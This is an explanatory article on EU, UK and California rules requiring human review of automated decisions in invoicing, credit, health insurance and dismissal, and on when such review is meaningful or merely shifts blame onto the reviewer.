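Article 14 generally requires that a person be able to stop the system, rather than approve every case. Exception handling or on-the-loop supervision could therefore comply, as long as the overseer can see enough to know when to act. Monthly spot-checks alone would not be enough, because nobody could stop the system while it was doing harm. The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule in areas such as policing and border control.

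The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and employment. It adopted the package that delayed them on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

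### California's rules on health care and dismissal

California's law on health insurers comes closest to requiring a full review of individual cases. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, AI may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground that the care is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, may do so, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The insurer must also periodically review the AI's performance. These details come from the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 1120*, 2024).

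The law restricts denials far more than approvals, which other staff may give. An insurer could apparently let AI approve straightforward requests and send everything else to a clinician. This is exception handling in which the effect on the patient determines which requests a person reviews. Sending only low-confidence cases to a clinician would break the law, because the AI could then issue a denial whenever its confidence was high. Reviews also have to be quick, since the insurer generally has five business days to decide a request for future treatment once it has the information it needs, and at most 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat.

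State senator Josh Becker defended the law by pointing to how rarely patients appeal (West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*, 2025). That is a good reason to have a clinician review a case before coverage is denied. A newer California law, AB 1979, applies a similar principle to hospitals and clinics by barring them from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement (PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*).

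On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision, and may not use the system's output if that person can't corroborate the decision or finds the output wrong or misleading. The law also entitles the employee to a written notice that names a human contact and, on request, to a description of the data about the employee that the system used (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026).

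The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of an AI that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer who opens the personnel file finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer can't dismiss the employee because of the flag. But the law allows the reviewer to corroborate the output with the data that produced it. A reviewer who only rereads the timecards will see the same absences and confirm the mistake.

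The law is also weaker than its nickname suggests in other ways. It does not define "primarily relies", which will probably lead to litigation, according to The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, complaining that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, according to Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. The new law leaves out hiring, promotion and independent contractors, which the vetoed bill covered (The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*).

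The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors handle enforcement. Earlier drafts, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, would have let workers sue for damages themselves. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which pays for 12.5 hours of work at the invoice reviewers' rate of $40 an hour. An employer that expected no other consequence might find it cheaper to risk the penalty than to investigate a difficult case properly, but a court can also add punitive damages and legal fees. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not rely mainly on the system.

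### Paying an invoice, refusing a loan, dismissing an employee

| Rule | Is exception handling enough? | Is spot-checking enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, where no exception applies | Only if people decide every case with a significant effect | No |
| GDPR Article 22 under the contract or consent exception; UK rules | Yes, if anyone affected can get a human review | Not without that right |
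| AI Act, Article 14 | Often, if the overseer can override and stop the system | Not alone |
| California, medical necessity | Only if every denial or modification goes to a clinician | No, though insurers must also review the AI's performance |
| California, dismissal and discipline | Only if a person corroborates every decision that relies primarily on AI | No |

None of these rules normally applies to the invoice company. The GDPR protects people, not businesses, so the packaging supplier can't invoke Article 22, and the AI Act does not list invoice processing as high-risk. The company can choose between approval, exception handling and spot-checking on cost alone. It should be a little more careful with self-employed suppliers, because their invoices contain personal data and a wrongly rejected bill could leave them unable to pay the rent.

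A lender in the EU may be able to automate a refusal under the contract exception, but then it needs staff who can reconsider the case. New EU consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, give borrowers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person also took part. Borrowers can ask for an explanation and a review of the decision. Sending only low-confidence applications to people will not by itself meet these requests, because many complaints will come from borrowers the AI was confident about refusing. The lender would do better to reserve some reviewers' time for them.

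Dismissal leaves the least room for automation. An employer in the EU would struggle to argue that it needs software to end a contract, and an employee who depends on her job can rarely refuse consent freely, so in practice a person has to take the decision. For people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, a separate EU directive explicitly requires this, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. British data protection law is more permissive, but a tribunal can still find a dismissal unfair under employment law.

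### What makes a review count

Courts have begun to examine what the human reviewer did. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that the reviewers' role was much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not explained their qualifications and knowledge.

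Authority is the most common condition in the legal texts. A reviewer has it only if she can overrule the AI without needing extra permission or hurting her own performance figures. Michigan's consultants suggested a rule that would have failed this condition, because reviewers would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the AI.

The reviewer also needs to understand the kind of decision she is reviewing and the evidence behind it. Under California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow for significant automated decisions from January 2027, a person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and can change the decision. For a loan, that information might include the applicant's payslips. For a dismissal, it would usually include the employee's own account, which may be the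 only evidence the AI lacked.

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. California limits how long a patient can wait for a decision, so an insurer under pressure to meet the deadline could shorten its reviews and still appear to comply. The requirement to consider the patient's history implies that the doctor has enough time to read it. A regulator could test this by comparing the length of each file with how long the doctor had it open.

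A company can gather evidence on all four conditions while it reviews cases. It could log which documents the reviewer opened, how long she spent and what she changed, and plant errors to measure what share she catches. Reviewers miss many errors under ordinary conditions, but no rule discussed here requires a particular detection rate, so a company might satisfy the law with a review that catches very few.

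### The nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator in that position may absorb the moral and legal blame when a highly automated system fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. People blame whoever was closest to the accident, though that person may have had little control over the system.

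One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control room light made it look closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the misleading light.

In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor monitoring of its drivers. Uber had chosen to give her the dull job of watching a car that nearly always drove well, which made such a lapse predictable.

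The invoice company could create a crumple zone without intending to. When all invoices go to seven reviewers, they miss 60 errors a month, so each reviewer approves eight or nine wrong invoices, worth about $3,400, while performing as well as the company expects. A reviewer's name on the duplicate packaging bill therefore does not show that she was careless. If her manager disciplines her, the company may never ask why her screen did not show recent payments.

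Generative AI can make responsibility even harder to assign. Relins and Birks point out that a risk score has a clear boundary, so an organisation can say what the system contributed and who is answerable for acting on it. The boundary is much less obvious when a manager dismisses an employee after reading an AI-written summary of the employee's record. The manager may sincerely believe the judgement was their own, although the AI's output determined which facts they saw.

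Legally, the organisation usually answers to the person affected, whether or not anyone reviewed the decision. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to Jake Moffatt, a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The GDPR also places the duties on the organisation, which can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching people's rights under Article 22. These rules stop a company from making the reviewer liable to the customer in its place, but they don't stop it from blaming her internally.

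### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies then also do harm, because they reassure the public and let governments adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have had to reject. Officials can promise that a person makes the final decision and then blame that person if something goes wrong.

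Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all for that decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the justification. Robodebt's formula averaged people's annual income, and having a clerk check the arithmetic would not have fixed that. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have had to defend the formula before it sent the first notice.

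Green's argument is strongest when the rule itself is wrong, as it was there. It is weaker as a case against reviewing individual decisions, because even a well-tested system will handle cases its designers did not foresee, such as that of the employee whose protected leave was missing from her timecards. Approving a system in advance can't correct those cases. His proposal also requires an agency willing to publish its evidence, and most private companies would have no equivalent of a public vote.

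Defenders of human involvement can also reply that it serves purposes besides accuracy. Someone who has lost her benefits or her job needs to reach a person who can pause the process while she explains her case. In Michigan, Grant Bauserman protested in time and the agency still took his tax refund. A named official responsible for his case, with the power to suspend collection, could have prevented that even if she had caught no errors beforehand. Naming an official also gives a court or regulator someone to question.

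This reply works only if the named person has that power. Under California's health insurance law, a letter telling a doctor of a denial must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for it, so the doctor can argue with the person who made the decision. The state's dismissal law requires only a contact who can give the employee more information, so an employer could name someone who had no part in the decision and cannot change it. That person would take calls from dismissed employees, which is close to the position Elish describes.

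A company can give the reviewer the power to halt a decision and still hold whoever chose the system and set the reviewer's workload responsible for system failures.
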